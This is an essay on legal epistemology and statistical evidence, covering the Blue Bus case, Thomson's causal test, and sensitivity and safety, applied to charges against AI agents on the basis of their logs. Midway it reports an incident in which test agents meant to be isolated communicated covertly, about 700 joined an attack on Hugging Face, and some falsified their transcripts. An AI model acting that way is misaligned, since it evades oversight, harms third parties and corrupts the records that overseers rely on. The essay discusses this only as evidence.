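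In an audit of nine commercial services, AgentProv accepted seven as genuine, while MET accepted one and RUT accepted two. Since nobody outside the companies knew what the services were running, these results can't show which method was right. A partly dishonest service can also escape detection, as one did in a simulation by using the genuine GPT-4o for half of its requests and the smaller GPT-4o-mini for the rest.

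Wang and colleagues warn that a failed audit does not prove that the provider swapped the model or did anything wrong, because the provider's setup can also change a model's choices. They advise auditors to look for other evidence, such as signs of hidden instructions.

### Which charge the ratio supports

The ratio of 1,574 supports a policy charge, the accusation that the agent's actions did not come from its claimed policy. The charge concerns the whole series of choices, so it can be true even though the claimed policy allowed each order.

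The same ratio does not establish an act charge, such as the charge that the agent should have sent the seventh order to B. A compliant agent would also have sent about half of its orders to A.

The policy charge still depends partly on group statistics. To turn the likelihood ratio of 1,574 into a probability that the agent deviated, the accuser needs prior odds, which usually come from how often similar agents deviate. A group charge rests only on the same kind of figure, the number of agents in the fleet that deviated. Someone who objects to any use of group frequencies against an individual would therefore object to the 94% probability, though perhaps not to the ratio. The accuser could report only the ratio and the false-alarm guarantee, but neither is the probability that the agent deviated, so neither can show that the evidence meets a standard of proof defined by probability.

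### Intent, cause and the accuracy of the claim

Even a very large ratio does not explain why the agent favoured supplier A. Its operator may have taken a bribe, a programmer may have made a mistake, or supplier B's website may have been rejecting orders. If each explanation makes an order to A 90% likely, each gives the same ratio of 1,574. The log cannot distinguish between them unless it records something else, such as error messages from B's website. For the same reason, it cannot show that anyone intended the agent to deviate.

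A test can flag agents that are behaving as expected. Gauthier and colleagues simulated 20 players of rock-paper-scissors, five of whom chose rock too often. For this simulation, they used a test that looks for players who could do better by switching to another move, rather than one that compares each player's choices with a claimed policy. The test correctly detected that the group was out of balance, but most of its alarms concerned the 15 players who were still choosing evenly. These players had not caused the imbalance. They were flagged because the extra rock had made paper more profitable for them.

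The claim may also be an honest mistake. If the purchasing agent runs on a language model, its operator may have told it to choose A half the time and then reported that instruction as the agent's policy. Language models are poor at following such instructions. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models to answer "1" 49% of the time, and the models answered "0" almost every time. In another experiment, five models had to assign a genetic fragment to one of two genes. All five worked out that they should pick gene A 40% of the time, but almost never picked it.

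Models can also fail to choose evenly when told to. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to simulate 50 flips of a fair coin without reasoning first. OpenAI's GPT 5.1 gave one side 84% of the time when the request was in English, but only 54% when it was in Chinese. An agent with a bias like the one seen in English could easily produce a log like the purchasing agent's.

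Newer models that reason before answering have the same weakness. Foster asked six models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, to choose between two letters with stated probabilities. None of them followed the probabilities reliably on their own, even when shown their earlier choices. Their choices came close to the stated probabilities when they could use an external random number generator.

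Foster also found that a log can look random when the choices are not. In a game where neither option was better, the model Gemma 4 chose the option listed first in all 1,440 replies. Each option still received half of the choices, because Foster had listed each one first half of the time. A purchasing agent that did the same would send 18 of 20 orders to A if A came first in 18 of the lists. If A came first in 10, the agent would appear to comply perfectly, even though none of its choices were random.

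In these cases a policy charge could be true even if nobody lied or tried to favour a supplier. An accuser who alleges dishonesty needs evidence of what the operator knew. If the operator tested the agent before describing its policy and saw that it nearly always chose A, those test results would matter more than another hundred logged orders.

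## Whether the conduct caused the evidence

The purchasing agent's log shows 18 orders to supplier A because the agent placed them, whereas the accident in the Blue Bus case did not cause the company's share of the traffic. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, the philosopher Thomson (1986) proposed a test based on this difference, under which evidence is individualised if it has an appropriate causal connection with the fact that the accuser has to prove.

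### Causes, effects and common causes

In Thomson's version of the bus case, a taxi weaves across the road and forces a driver into a parked car. The driver can see only that it was a taxi. Red Cab ran six out of ten taxis in town that night and Green Cab ran the rest, so the probability that a Red Cab taxi caused the crash is 0.6.

Thomson then imagines better evidence. A witness might testify that the taxi looked red. If it was red, its colour would explain why it looked that way, so the testimony would be an effect of the alleged fact. Or Red Cab might have given its drivers a party that evening which became a drunken brawl. The party would help explain why one of its taxis was weaving, so it would be a cause. Or a red taxi with an apparently drunk driver might have hit a parked car four blocks further on, shortly afterwards. The driver's drunkenness would then explain both crashes. Thomson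 sees no such link between the crash and the six-in-ten figure.

The causal link must involve something that distinguishes the accused from the other suspects. The injured driver's belief that she saw a taxi is individualised evidence that a taxi hit her, because the vehicle being a taxi would explain her belief. It isn't individualised evidence against Red Cab, because being red doesn't make a vehicle look more like a taxi.

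This requirement also rules out the evidence in the prison yard case. A prisoner who joined the attack is one of the reasons the number of attackers was 99. But the number would have been 99 whichever prisoner had stayed out, so nothing that sets him apart from the others contributed to it. The same reasoning applies to the spectators at the rodeo.

Thomson's test also fits some of the experiments on mock jurors. In the case of the dead dog, the accident caused the tyre tracks, but their pattern came from the tread, which some grey buses shared. The tracks are therefore individualised evidence against buses with that tread, but not against Blue Bus, and few mock jurors found the company liable. If the weigh-station attendant's record was correct, the bus's colour caused it, and most mock jurors found the company liable on that evidence.

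Statistical evidence can also meet the test. In Thomson's example, a job applicant claims that an employer rejected him because of his race, and shows that the racial make-up of its workforce differs widely from that of the local population. An intention to discriminate would explain both the make-up of the workforce and the rejection, so the statistics are individualised evidence.

### Why it should matter

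In Thomson's view, a causal link provides a guarantee, so that a correct verdict is not "just luck" for the jury. She does not claim that the link makes evidence more reliable, and she accepts that an eyewitness may be less reliable than a good statistic.

She explains this with two lotteries. In the first, Alfred knows that Bert holds 5 of the 100 tickets, and concludes that Bert will lose. In the second, the organisers draw the winner from the ticket stubs. Alice knows that a ticket seller tore up Bertha's stub before the draw, and concludes that Bertha will lose. Both turn out to be right. Bertha lost because of the torn stub that Alice knew about, but the number of tickets Bert held didn't make him lose, so Alfred was merely lucky to be right.

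Suppose Alfred tells Bert, "I know you are going to lose," and Bert throws away tickets he would need to collect a prize promptly. Bert could complain if he learned that Alfred had relied only on the odds. Thomson thinks his complaint would be just as strong whether he lost or won, because Alfred invited him to take a risk without having the inside information that "I know" implies. A jury does more than invite someone to rely on its word, because its verdict triggers the penalty. Thomson concludes that a jury that convicts without a guarantee wrongs even a guilty defendant.

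That conclusion is easy to accept about a jury that tosses a coin, another of Thomson's examples, but harder to accept about a jury with strong statistics. Relying on a witness whose identifications are right 70% of the time leads to as many wrong verdicts as relying on a 70% market share. Thomson's requirement therefore protects no more innocent defendants than a probability threshold does. Its value must lie in how correct verdicts come about, which gives someone who cares only about accuracy no reason to want it. Thomson calls it a very hard question why individualised evidence makes people less reluctant to impose liability, and says only that she has considerable sympathy with those who require such evidence.

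### Thin evidence, lying witnesses and motives

The law professor Schmalbeck (1986), in *The Trouble with Statistical Evidence*, replied that the Red Cab case troubles people because there is so little evidence. A juror may doubt that the true probability is close to 60%, since one company might have worse drivers or mostly serve the airport. As an extreme example, Schmalbeck imagined a lawyer who asks the judge to look out of the courthouse window, where three of the first five taxis are red. Statistics on accidents, traffic offences and routes might leave the estimate at 60% but make a juror more willing to rely on it.

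This explains some of the discomfort about Red Cab, but Thomson has another case in which the numbers are less open to doubt. Tice and Simonson separately try to kill the same man, and both fire at once. Tice fires 95 pellets, Simonson fires 5, and a single pellet kills the man. The probability that it came from Tice's gun is 0.95, and the jury can be entirely confident of the count. Thomson expects readers to be at least as uncomfortable about convicting Tice of murder as about holding Red Cab liable.

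Witnesses who lie or make mistakes raise a different problem for Thomson's causal condition. Suppose a witness names Blue Bus out of spite, and nobody challenges her. Her testimony fails the condition because the colour of the bus did not cause it, yet a court may properly find against the company. The philosopher Martin Smith makes this objection in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* Blome-Tillmann argues in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law* that Thomson's account wrongly implies that an innocent person can be convicted only if someone is at fault.

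Thomson suggests that the jury in a civil case must believe it more likely than not that some fact before it guarantees liability. In a criminal case, it must be sure of this beyond reasonable doubt. A jury can reasonably but mistakenly believe that it has such a guarantee, so it can convict an innocent person without being at fault. If the only evidence is market share, the jury has no fact that could guarantee liability.

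The same idea answers Schauer's point that trust in any witness relies on a generalisation, which Thomson accepts. If other colours often look red to a witness, the jury should be less sure that the taxi's colour explains what he saw. Statistics may support a claim about what caused the evidence, but the case must include such a claim.

A stricter test that accepted only trace evidence, meaning evidence that is an effect of the crime, would exclude motive, because a motive comes before the crime. Yet courts accept evidence of motive. Thomson's test allows it for the same reason it allows evidence of the drivers' party, because a motive can help cause the act. A payment from supplier A to the purchasing agent's operator before the 20 orders would be evidence of motive.

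But once causes count, it is hard to say why the party should count and the size of the fleet should not. Putting more taxis on the road also makes a company more likely to have caused a given accident. Thomson could answer that the party, unlike the size of the fleet, explains the bad driving. Yet the plaintiff has to prove that the taxi was red, and the number of red taxis seems to bear on that as directly as the party does. *Proof Paradoxes*, a study of Thomson's argument, tries to replace her vague notion of causality with one based on the work of the philosopher James Woodward. Roughly, Woodward holds that one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. This definition may not exclude the size of the fleet, because changing the number of red taxis would also change how many accidents they cause.

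### Some such crime, or this one

Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026) draw a different distinction in *Profiling vs. Case-Specific Evidence*. They discuss profile evidence, which shows that the accused has some lasting characteristic, such as a criminal record, and that people with it commit the type of crime in question more often than other people do. They argue that such evidence may support the generic claim that the accused committed some crime of that type at some time, but that a criminal court usually has to decide the specific claim that the accused committed this one.

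They contrast it with case-specific evidence, meaning facts about particular times and places that are presumed to be causally connected with the crime. The same characteristic can appear in either kind of evidence. If a witness saw a young man leave the burgled house, the fact that the defendant is a young man counts against him. But if the prosecution shows only that young men commit more burglaries, Di Bello and colleagues say it has no evidence that he committed this one. Motive can be case-specific even though it comes before the crime, for example when records show that the accused had a dispute with the victim.

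Their argument uses likelihood ratios, so it is meant to persuade people who think that probability is the right measure of evidence. In their numerical example, people with previous convictions make up 1% of the population but commit most of the burglaries. Their share varies across four types of burglary, each of which accounts for a quarter of the total. Dividing each share by 1% gives the approximate likelihood ratio for a previous conviction:

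| Burglaries | Share committed by people with previous convictions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Wealthy area, daytime | 40% | 40 |
| Wealthy area, night | 70% | 70 |
| Low-income area, daytime | 90% | 90 |
| Low-income area, night | 95% | 95 |
| All burglaries | 74% | 74 |

The generic ratio is 74. For a daytime burglary in a wealthy area, the specific ratio is only 40, so a prosecutor who used the generic figure would make the evidence look nearly twice as strong as it is. If nobody knows which type of burglary it was, Di Bello and colleagues call the specific ratio "effectively undefined", because it could be anywhere from 40 to 95. They compare this to eyewitness testimony where nobody knows the distance or the lighting. They think the court should then admit that it cannot tell whether the testimony is evidence at all, rather than average over the possible conditions.

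The example does not support so strong a conclusion. Every ratio in the table is far above 1, so a previous conviction makes guilt more probable whatever the type of burglary. Elsewhere in the paper, Di Bello and colleagues describe the specific ratio as close to one, which contradicts these figures. Their argument would be stronger if people with records committed hardly any burglaries of some type, such as one that required unusual skills. When the type is unknown, a probabilist can average the four shares, weighting each by how common that type is, which gives 74 again.

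A ratio of 40 can still leave guilt very improbable. Suppose that one of a town's 10,000 adults committed the daytime burglary, and that 100 of them have previous convictions. There is a 40% chance that the burglar is one of those 100, which is 0.4%, or 1 in 250, for each of them. The record has raised the probability of guilt from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 250, which is still far below any standard of proof. So the profile evidence in this example does bear on the specific crime, but it is insufficient because there are so many other suspects.

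Di Bello and colleagues do not count the prisoners or the gatecrashers as cases of profile evidence, because being in the yard or at the rodeo is only incidentally connected with the wrongdoing. Even if they did, their distinction between generic and specific guilt would not explain the prison case. The figure of 99 in 100 concerns this attack, in this yard, on this day, so the probability of the specific charge is 0.99. To reject the statistical evidence, they would have to rely on their other requirement, a causal connection between the evidence and the crime, which is close to Thomson's test.

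### Seven hundred agents and one agent

Thomson wrote about taxis and shotguns, and Di Bello and colleagues wrote about burglars and drug smugglers. None of them discussed AI agents, so applying their tests to agents means extending those tests, starting with the group charge.

In a July 2026 incident, OpenAI was running a test with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. According to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Participation was highest, at over 90%, among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, though some of them may have joined only briefly.

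Suppose an accuser picks one of the 533 and offers only that percentage as evidence. The probability that this agent joined is above 0.9, which is roughly the criminal standard. The charge still fails Thomson's test, for the same reason that the case against a prisoner does. If this agent joined, it helped to raise the percentage, but the percentage doesn't distinguish it from the agents that stayed out.

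The percentage also depends on which group the agent is counted in. The same agent belonged to the group of about 1,200 on the board, 58% of which joined, and to the group of at least 20,000 that OpenAI launched, at most 3.5% of which joined. A probabilist would prefer the narrowest group because it is defined by the most information about the agent, but an accuser who didn't know how long the agent had been on the board could not use it.

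The agent's own transcript is a different kind of evidence. Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 transcripts, each recording the actions and reasoning of a single agent. If a transcript contains entries in which the agent takes part in the attack, the agent's participation would explain those entries. They therefore count as individualised evidence on Thomson's test and as case-specific evidence on Di Bello and colleagues' account.

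However, agents had falsified parts of about 7% of these transcripts, so the transcripts are not logs in the strict sense. A false entry is like a lying witness's testimony, because the act it reports did not cause it. The falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were all small tests and easy to spot, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones. Most of the transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity.

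The 7% and the 90% are both group frequencies, but only the 7% affects how confident a court can be that an incriminating entry has the usual cause, just as a witness's error rate does. Judging by the falsifications found, the chance that any particular entry is false is much lower than 7%, because a falsified transcript could contain just a few false entries among many genuine ones. An accuser could check an important entry against the messages that the agent left on the board.

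Someone also has to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Wijk and colleagues had other AI agents do most of the reading, and those agents made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to catch. If an accuser relies on an AI-written summary, then the agent's conduct must have caused what is in the transcript, and what is in the transcript must have caused what is in the summary.

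### The policy as a cause

Thomson's hiring example is close to the policy charge. A policy of favouring supplier A would explain a log with 18 orders to A, just as an employer's intention to discriminate would explain the make-up of its workforce. The log is also case-specific, since it records particular orders on particular dates. Using last year's log to show that the agent deviated this year would be more like using a criminal record.

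A compliant agent could have produced the same log by chance, in which case the claimed policy would have caused it. So even though the log passes the causal test, the court still needs to know how often similar agents deviate to judge how sure it can be that a deviating policy was responsible.

Thomson's remarks on statistics suggest that she would allow this, because the frequency only helps the court to judge a causal claim. *The Blue Bus Paradox is not about Statistics* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which a court may base its prior probabilities only on frequencies that track a stable causal disposition of the agent or system at issue. The agent's own past choices could meet that condition, but the rate at which other agents deviate might not, unless there is reason to think that they share its dispositions, for example because they are copies of one model. If no suitable frequency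 exists, the accuser has no prior odds to multiply by the likelihood ratio of 1,574.

### Which orders were deviations

Suppose the court is now certain that the agent picks A 90% of the time, and the accuser wants the court to find that the seventh order, which went to A, was a deviation. The agent's overall rate works like a profile for this charge, because it doesn't single out any order.

The rate does give a probability. In 100 orders the agent sends about 90 to A, whereas the claimed policy would have sent about 50. If deviation only ever turned a B choice into an A choice, then 40 of the 90 orders to A are excess and the other 50 would have gone to A anyway:

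excess share = (0.9 − 0.5)/0.9 = 0.44

So even if the policy charge is proved beyond any doubt, the probability that the seventh order was a deviation is only 44%, which is too low to prove it in a civil court.

The assumption matters here because deviation might also have turned some A choices into Bs. At the extreme, all 10 orders that went to B would have gone to A under the claimed policy. The 90 orders that went to A would then include all 50 that should have gone to B, making the share 50/90, or 56%. The true share could be anywhere from 44% to 56%, so it could be above or below the civil threshold. More orders would not narrow the range, because the log doesn't record what the agent would have chosen under the other policy.

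Some American courts use the same arithmetic when people claim that a drug or chemical made them ill. Relative risk is the rate of a disease among people exposed to the substance, divided by the rate among similar unexposed people. If 20 in 1,000 exposed people fall ill and 10 in 1,000 unexposed people do, the relative risk is 2, and 10 of the 20 cases among the exposed are excess. These courts accept such figures as proof that the substance probably caused a particular person's illness only if the relative risk is above 2. A federal appeals court applied this reasoning in 1995 to claims that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused birth defects.

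For the purchasing agent, the equivalent of relative risk is the actual probability of choosing A divided by the claimed one. That is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, the number by which each order to A multiplies the likelihood ratio. Twenty orders can together produce a ratio of 1,574 for the policy charge, but the charge about the seventh order has only its own 1.8. The result depends heavily on how probable the claimed policy made the action:

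| Claimed chance of picking A | Actual chance | Ratio | Excess share of the A choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 1.8 | 44% |
| 50% | 100% | 2 | 50% |
| 30% | 90% | 3 | 67% |
| 10% | 90% | 9 | 89% |
| 5% | 90% | 18 | 94% |

If the claimed policy picks A half the time, the excess share is at most 50%, even for an agent that always picks A. An act charge based on frequencies alone can succeed only if the claimed policy would rarely have taken the action.

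Critics of the relative-risk rule, notably the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins, point out that the excess share is not the probability that the substance caused a given case. A chemical may give someone at fifty a disease that they would otherwise have had at seventy. That person has been harmed, but a study that counts lifetime cases will show no excess. The probability of causation can therefore be higher than the excess share, as it can for the purchasing agent if deviation worked in both directions. A plaintiff may also differ from the average person in the study. *Scientific Uncertainty and Causation in Tort Law*, by Geistfeld, addresses a separate dispute over whether courts should demand epidemiological studies at all. That dispute matters to many plaintiffs because, as Brennan reports in *Causal Chains and Statistical Links*, many commentators regard proof of causation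 as the main obstacle to just outcomes in toxic injury claims.

Anyone who accepts Thomson's test has a more basic objection. On the rule's own assumption, a relative risk of 5 makes it 80% probable that the substance caused a plaintiff's illness, but that is again a proportion in a group, like Blue Bus's 80% of the traffic. The last row of the table has the same problem. That agent is in much the same position as Tice, who certainly tried to kill and fired 95 of the 100 pellets. Thomson would not convict Tice of murder, but she has no objection to convicting him of attempted murder, which does not depend on whose pellet hit. The policy charge likewise does not depend on which orders were deviations.

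The comparison with Tice is imperfect because one particular pellet did hit the victim, even if nobody can tell who fired it. If the agent never used the 50% policy, there may be no fact about which supplier it would have picked for the seventh order under that policy. An operator can avoid this difficulty by having the agent draw each choice from an external random number generator and record the draw. If the seventh draw was B but the agent ordered from A, the log shows a deviation on that order, and the accuser doesn't need to rely on frequencies.

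## Whether the evidence would have been different had the accused complied

Thomson looked for a causal link between the wrongdoing and the evidence. Enoch and colleagues reject the causal theory of knowledge that they see behind her account, and ask instead whether the court would still have found against the accused if the accused had been innocent. If it would have, they think something is wrong with the finding, even if it is correct.

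### Sensitivity

A person's belief is sensitive if they would most probably not have held it had it been false. Testing a verdict for sensitivity involves imagining the situation most like the real one in which the accused is innocent, working out what evidence the court would have had, and considering whether the court would have reached the same verdict.

Suppose a court holds Blue Bus liable only because it owns 70% of the buses. If a red bus had caused the accident, Blue Bus would still have owned 70% of the buses and the court would still have held it liable, so the finding is insensitive. A finding based on a reasonably good eyewitness is sensitive, because she would probably have reported a red bus if there had been one. The two beliefs about lottery tickets differ in the same way. If the ticket had won, someone relying on the odds would still have believed it had lost, but someone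 who checked the newspaper would probably have read that it had won.

Enoch and colleagues count a DNA match as sensitive because the police would almost certainly not have found the suspect's DNA at the scene if the suspect had not been there. The match still looks statistical, since its strength depends on how rare the profile is. Accounts based on what is normal have more difficulty with DNA evidence.

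Evidence can make a claim probable without being sensitive to whether the claim is true. In a town where 70% of the buses are blue, a witness who says "blue" whatever she sees will be right about 70% of the time, as often as the reliable witness. But she would have said "blue" about a red bus too. A court that knows only how often she is right can't tell which kind of witness she is.

Whether evidence is sensitive also depends on what we hold fixed when we imagine the accused innocent. If a burglar had been innocent, there would usually have been no burglary, and so no trial or conviction. On that reading, even a conviction based on bare statistics would be sensitive. Enoch and Spectre, in *Sensitivity, Safety, and the Law*, therefore hold the crime and the trial fixed and change only the part the accused played, on the grounds that statistical evidence seems equally suspicious whether a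 crime is rare or common. The rule is sensible, but it rests on the same intuitions that sensitivity is meant to explain.

### Good evidence that fails, and statistics that pass

The legal scholar Michael Pardo argues that some good evidence is insensitive. In one of his cases, a video shows the defendant dropping a container of toxic waste down a drain that leads to a lake. The pipe has a hook in it, and there is a very small chance that the container caught on it. If the waste had not reached the lake, it would have been because the container caught on the hook, and the video would have looked the same. The finding that the defendant polluted the lake is therefore insensitive. Pardo based the case on an example by the philosopher Ernest Sosa, in which someone drops a rubbish bag down a chute and seems to know, a moment later, that it has reached the basement.

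Enoch and Spectre reply that the details matter, because if the defendant had not polluted the lake, he might have dumped the waste somewhere else, and then there would have been no such video. They add that if Pardo fills in the details so that the video really is insensitive, people will start to find it problematic. That prediction is doubtful, since a court would hardly trust the video less after learning that the defendant would have used this drain anyway.

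They have a better answer to another of Pardo's cases. A defendant had a kilogram of a drug, and the offence requires at least 500 grams. The chemist's method overstates weights by up to a gram, so it could have wrongly put 499.5 grams above the limit. An amount just under the limit is the closest innocent alternative in weight, but it isn't necessarily what the defendant would have had instead of a kilogram. He might have had none, and the chemist would have reported that correctly.

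In other cases, the statistics pass the test. Gardiner, in *Legal Burdens of Proof and Statistical Evidence*, discusses an example of Blome-Tillmann's. Fern is the first to slip through an open gate at a concert, and others follow her. The venue sold only 10 seats, but 80 people attend. Most of the others would not have slipped in if Fern hadn't, so the proportion of gatecrashers is sensitive to her guilt. Yet it still seems wrong to convict her on that proportion alone. Enoch and Spectre answer that if the court knows about Fern's influence, the crowd is individual evidence against her. If it doesn't, they would keep the proportion fixed when imagining that she had not slipped in, which makes the finding insensitive again. The answer works, but it makes sensitivity depend on what the court knows as well as on what would have happened.

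Gardiner also points out that no false verdict can be sensitive. If a convicted person is innocent, the situation in which they are innocent is the actual one, and there the court convicted them. If proof required a sensitive verdict, no court could properly convict an innocent person, even when a skilful forger had deceived everyone. Enoch and colleagues avoid this problem by claiming less. They accept that misleading evidence of any kind can be insensitive, and say only that bare statistics are insensitive even when they are good. They treat sensitivity as a merit in evidence, and do not claim that knowledge always requires it.

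### Safety

Pardo and the philosopher Duncan Pritchard prefer safety. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. Someone who reads the right time from an erratic clock has an unsafe belief, because they could easily have read the wrong time. The case against a prisoner in the yard also seems unsafe, since this prisoner could easily have been the one who took no part.

Safety differs from a low probability of error. In *Legal Evidence and Knowledge*, Gardiner compares a ticket in a lottery of 10,000 with a man who tells someone his middle name. More than one man in 10,000 might give a wrong answer, but this man would have had to lie or be confused to do so. The ticket could have won with hardly anything else being different.

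Pardo argues that eyewitness testimony is safer than market share. In ten accidents caused by red buses, a court that relied on Blue Bus's market share would get all ten wrong, while one that relied on a 70% accurate witness would get about three wrong. Enoch and Spectre object that Pardo chose the cases that favour him. In ten accidents caused by blue buses, relying on market share would produce no errors, and relying on the witness would produce about three. Over 100 accidents, of which blue buses caused 70, each method would produce about 30 errors. Pardo's comparison shows only what happens when Blue Bus is innocent, which is what sensitivity already measures.

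It is also unclear how many close possibilities of error a belief can have and still be safe. If it can have none, testimony from a witness who is wrong 30% of the time is unsafe, and courts should reject it. If it can have a few, the belief that a lottery ticket lost may be safe too, and safety no longer explains what is wrong with statistical evidence. Closeness can also depend on irrelevant facts. If Red Bus has much stricter safety rules than Blue Bus, an accident involving a red bus is a more remote possibility, so the market share might count as safe evidence against Blue Bus. Enoch and Spectre think this evidence would still seem suspicious.

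They also describe a juror who would vote to convict regardless of the evidence. If the defendant is guilty and could not easily have been innocent, the juror's belief in guilt is safe. The belief is still flawed because it is not sensitive, meaning the juror would have held it even if the defendant had been innocent.

### Knowledge and its alternatives

Perhaps sensitivity and safety matter only because they are signs of knowledge. The philosopher Sarah Moss holds that legal proof requires knowledge. To fit civil cases, she argues that people can know probabilities, so a court can know that a defendant is *probably* liable without knowing that the defendant is liable. Blome-Tillmann and the philosopher Clayton Littlejohn also defend knowledge accounts. They find bare statistics especially troubling because a court that relies only on market share can tell in advance that it will not know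 whether the defendant is liable, whereas a court that trusts a convincing liar does not realise that it lacks knowledge. As early as 1902, Maine's highest court wrote that however good the odds on a throw of dice, the result would "still be utterly unknown".

Gardiner doubts that proof requires knowledge. Nobody can know something false, but a jury can properly convict an innocent person if the evidence is compelling enough. Knowledge also seems too easy to acquire. A surgeon can know from casual conversation that a neighbour went to Tenerife in 2015, but she should have much better evidence before deciding which kidney to remove. Judges and scholars have long argued about the meaning of "reasonable doubt", which is odd if the answer is as familiar as knowledge.

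*Probability of Guilt* (Günther 2025) avoids the first difficulty by requiring a rational belief in guilt, which can be false. *Reconsidering the rule of consideration* (Smartt 2020) objects that Moss's account depends on a moral norm, roughly a duty to keep in mind that a person may be an exception to a generalisation. If so, her account relies largely on ethics, and a critic of statistical verdicts could appeal to that duty directly.

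Gardiner proposes dropping the knowledge requirement and keeping some of the ingredients of knowledge, such as ruling out the relevant alternatives. A birdwatcher who claims to have seen a house sparrow must be able to tell it from a wren, but need not be able to tell it from a lifelike robot. To rule out an alternative, a person needs some evidence that distinguishes it from the truth. The 99% figure does not distinguish a prisoner who attacked the guard from the one who refused, but a guard who thinks he recognised an attacker has evidence that does, though he may be mistaken.

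This account explains the difference between the two kinds of evidence well, but it needs a rule for which alternatives count. If they include every way an innocent person might end up on trial, ordinary testimony fails as proof. If they exclude anything very improbable, a probabilist could say that the chance of the accused being the one innocent prisoner among 100 is small enough to ignore.

### The charge of fetishism

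Enoch and colleagues pose a more basic problem for all these accounts. Suppose you must choose the criminal courts under which your children will live. One system convicts only when its courts know, or think they know, that the accused is guilty. The other doesn't require knowledge but convicts fewer innocent people. Enoch and colleagues think choosing the first would be a fetish, because it would put your children at greater risk for the sake of a philosophical distinction.

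Enoch, Fisher and Spectre, in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, extend the charge to justification, certainty and every other epistemic status. They also apply it to wrongful acquittals, asking how many more assaults and murders a society should accept so that its courts can have knowledge. They allow that aiming at knowledge might make courts more accurate, but then accuracy would be the reason to do it. Similarly, a lecturer who entertains students only to help them learn more does not value entertainment for itself.

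Moss replies that a rule against convicting without knowledge cannot increase wrongful convictions, since nobody can know that an innocent person is guilty. But real jurors can only try to follow the rule, and they will sometimes think they know when they don't. We would need experiments to find out whether trying to follow it reduces their errors. Ross (2021), in *Rehabilitating Statistical Evidence*, likewise resists arguments that apply norms for individual inquirers to courts.

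The charge is convincing against anyone who would accept more wrongful convictions just to have knowledge. It is less damaging to someone who thinks a defendant has a right not to lose on a certain kind of evidence, because rights can justify some loss of accuracy. Enoch and colleagues accept in principle that rights can do this, but they defend sensitivity on different grounds, arguing that people have less reason to obey the law if their conduct makes no difference to the verdict.

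### Counting errors among the innocent

In *Knowledge, Evidence, and Naked Statistics*, Roush gives sensitivity a practical meaning without relying on the value of knowledge. She uses two probabilities rather than what would have happened in an imagined situation. The chance of a positive result should be high if the accusation is true and low if it is false.

One of her examples compares two factory inspectors. Suppose one in 1,000 of the factory's protective masks is defective. One inspector approves every mask without looking. The other uses a detector that is wrong about one mask in 1,000, whether the mask is good or defective. Both are right 99.9% of the time. But in a million masks, the first inspector approves all 1,000 defective ones, while the second approves about one of them and rejects about 999 good ones. If a batch of 10,000 contains 5,000 defective masks, the first inspector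 makes 5,000 errors and the second about 10.

The same contrast appears in the prison yard. A court that convicted all 100 prisoners on the 99% figure would make one error, which would certainly be convicting the innocent prisoner. A test that was right 99% of the time about guilty and innocent prisoners alike would also make about one error, but it would almost always be acquitting a guilty prisoner. Anyone who thinks convicting the innocent is worse has a reason to prefer the test, and that reason has nothing to do with knowledge. The same reason fits the choice of courts for one's children, which depended on the risk of convicting the innocent.

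The base rate still matters, so a court that used Roush's version would also need a standard of proof.

### What a compliant agent's log would have looked like

These writers discuss human defendants, but their tests also apply to an agent accused on the basis of its log. The group charge is insensitive because if the accused agent had complied, 98 of the 100 agents would have deviated instead of 99, and the accuser would still have charged it.

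The purchasing agent claims to choose supplier A half the time. Suppose the accuser decided beforehand to bring a policy charge against any agent that sent at least 18 of its 20 orders to A. A compliant agent would do that in only about 2 of every 10,000 runs, so the accuser would most probably not have charged this agent if it had complied. The policy charge is therefore sensitive by Enoch and colleagues' definition.

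| Basis of the finding | Chance of the finding if the accusation is true | Chance of the finding if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Bus's market share | 100% | 100% |
| A witness who is 70% accurate with either colour | 70% | 30% |
| Group charge against any agent in the fleet | 100% | 100% |
| Policy charge for 18 or more orders to A | 68% if the agent picks A 90% of the time | 0.02% |

The policy charge protects innocent agents far better than the witness protects innocent bus companies. It is worse at catching small deviations, since an agent that picks A 60% of the time would send 18 or more orders to A in only about 0.4% of runs.

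A stricter definition of sensitivity leaves out "most probably" and requires that the accuser would not have charged the agent had it complied. A compliant agent chooses at random, and nothing about its situation settles which choices it would have made, so it *might* have produced the same log the accuser holds. It is then hard to maintain that the log *would* have been different. Perhaps there is no fact about what the log would have been, only about what it might have been and how probable each possibility was.

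That is a poor reason to reject the charge, because the strict definition would also exclude most of the evidence that courts accept. The newspaper might have misprinted the winning numbers, and the witness might have mistaken red for blue. Enoch and colleagues included "most probably" partly because a situation with a misprint may be just as close to reality as one without. Besides, the objection to market share was that it would certainly have been the same if Blue Bus had been innocent, whereas the log would almost certainly have been different if the agent had complied.

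Roush's version suits the log better than either definition, because the probability it requires can be calculated from the claimed policy. The false-alarm guarantee in sequential testing limits how many compliant agents an accuser flags, so it also guarantees sensitivity in her sense.

How the accuser arrived at the charge matters as much as the log. An accuser who reads the log first and then alleges a secret schedule that matches it would certainly have charged a compliant agent too, so the charge is as insensitive to whether the agent complied as one based on market share.

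The figure of 0.02% is also right only if nothing else pushed the orders towards A. Suppose supplier B's website was rejecting orders and the agent's rules required it to retry with A. The outage was part of the agent's situation, so we should keep it in place when we imagine the agent complying. A compliant agent would then have left the same log. In Gardiner's terms, the outage is a relevant alternative that the count of orders cannot rule out. The accuser could rule it out with B's server records or with orders that other customers placed that day.

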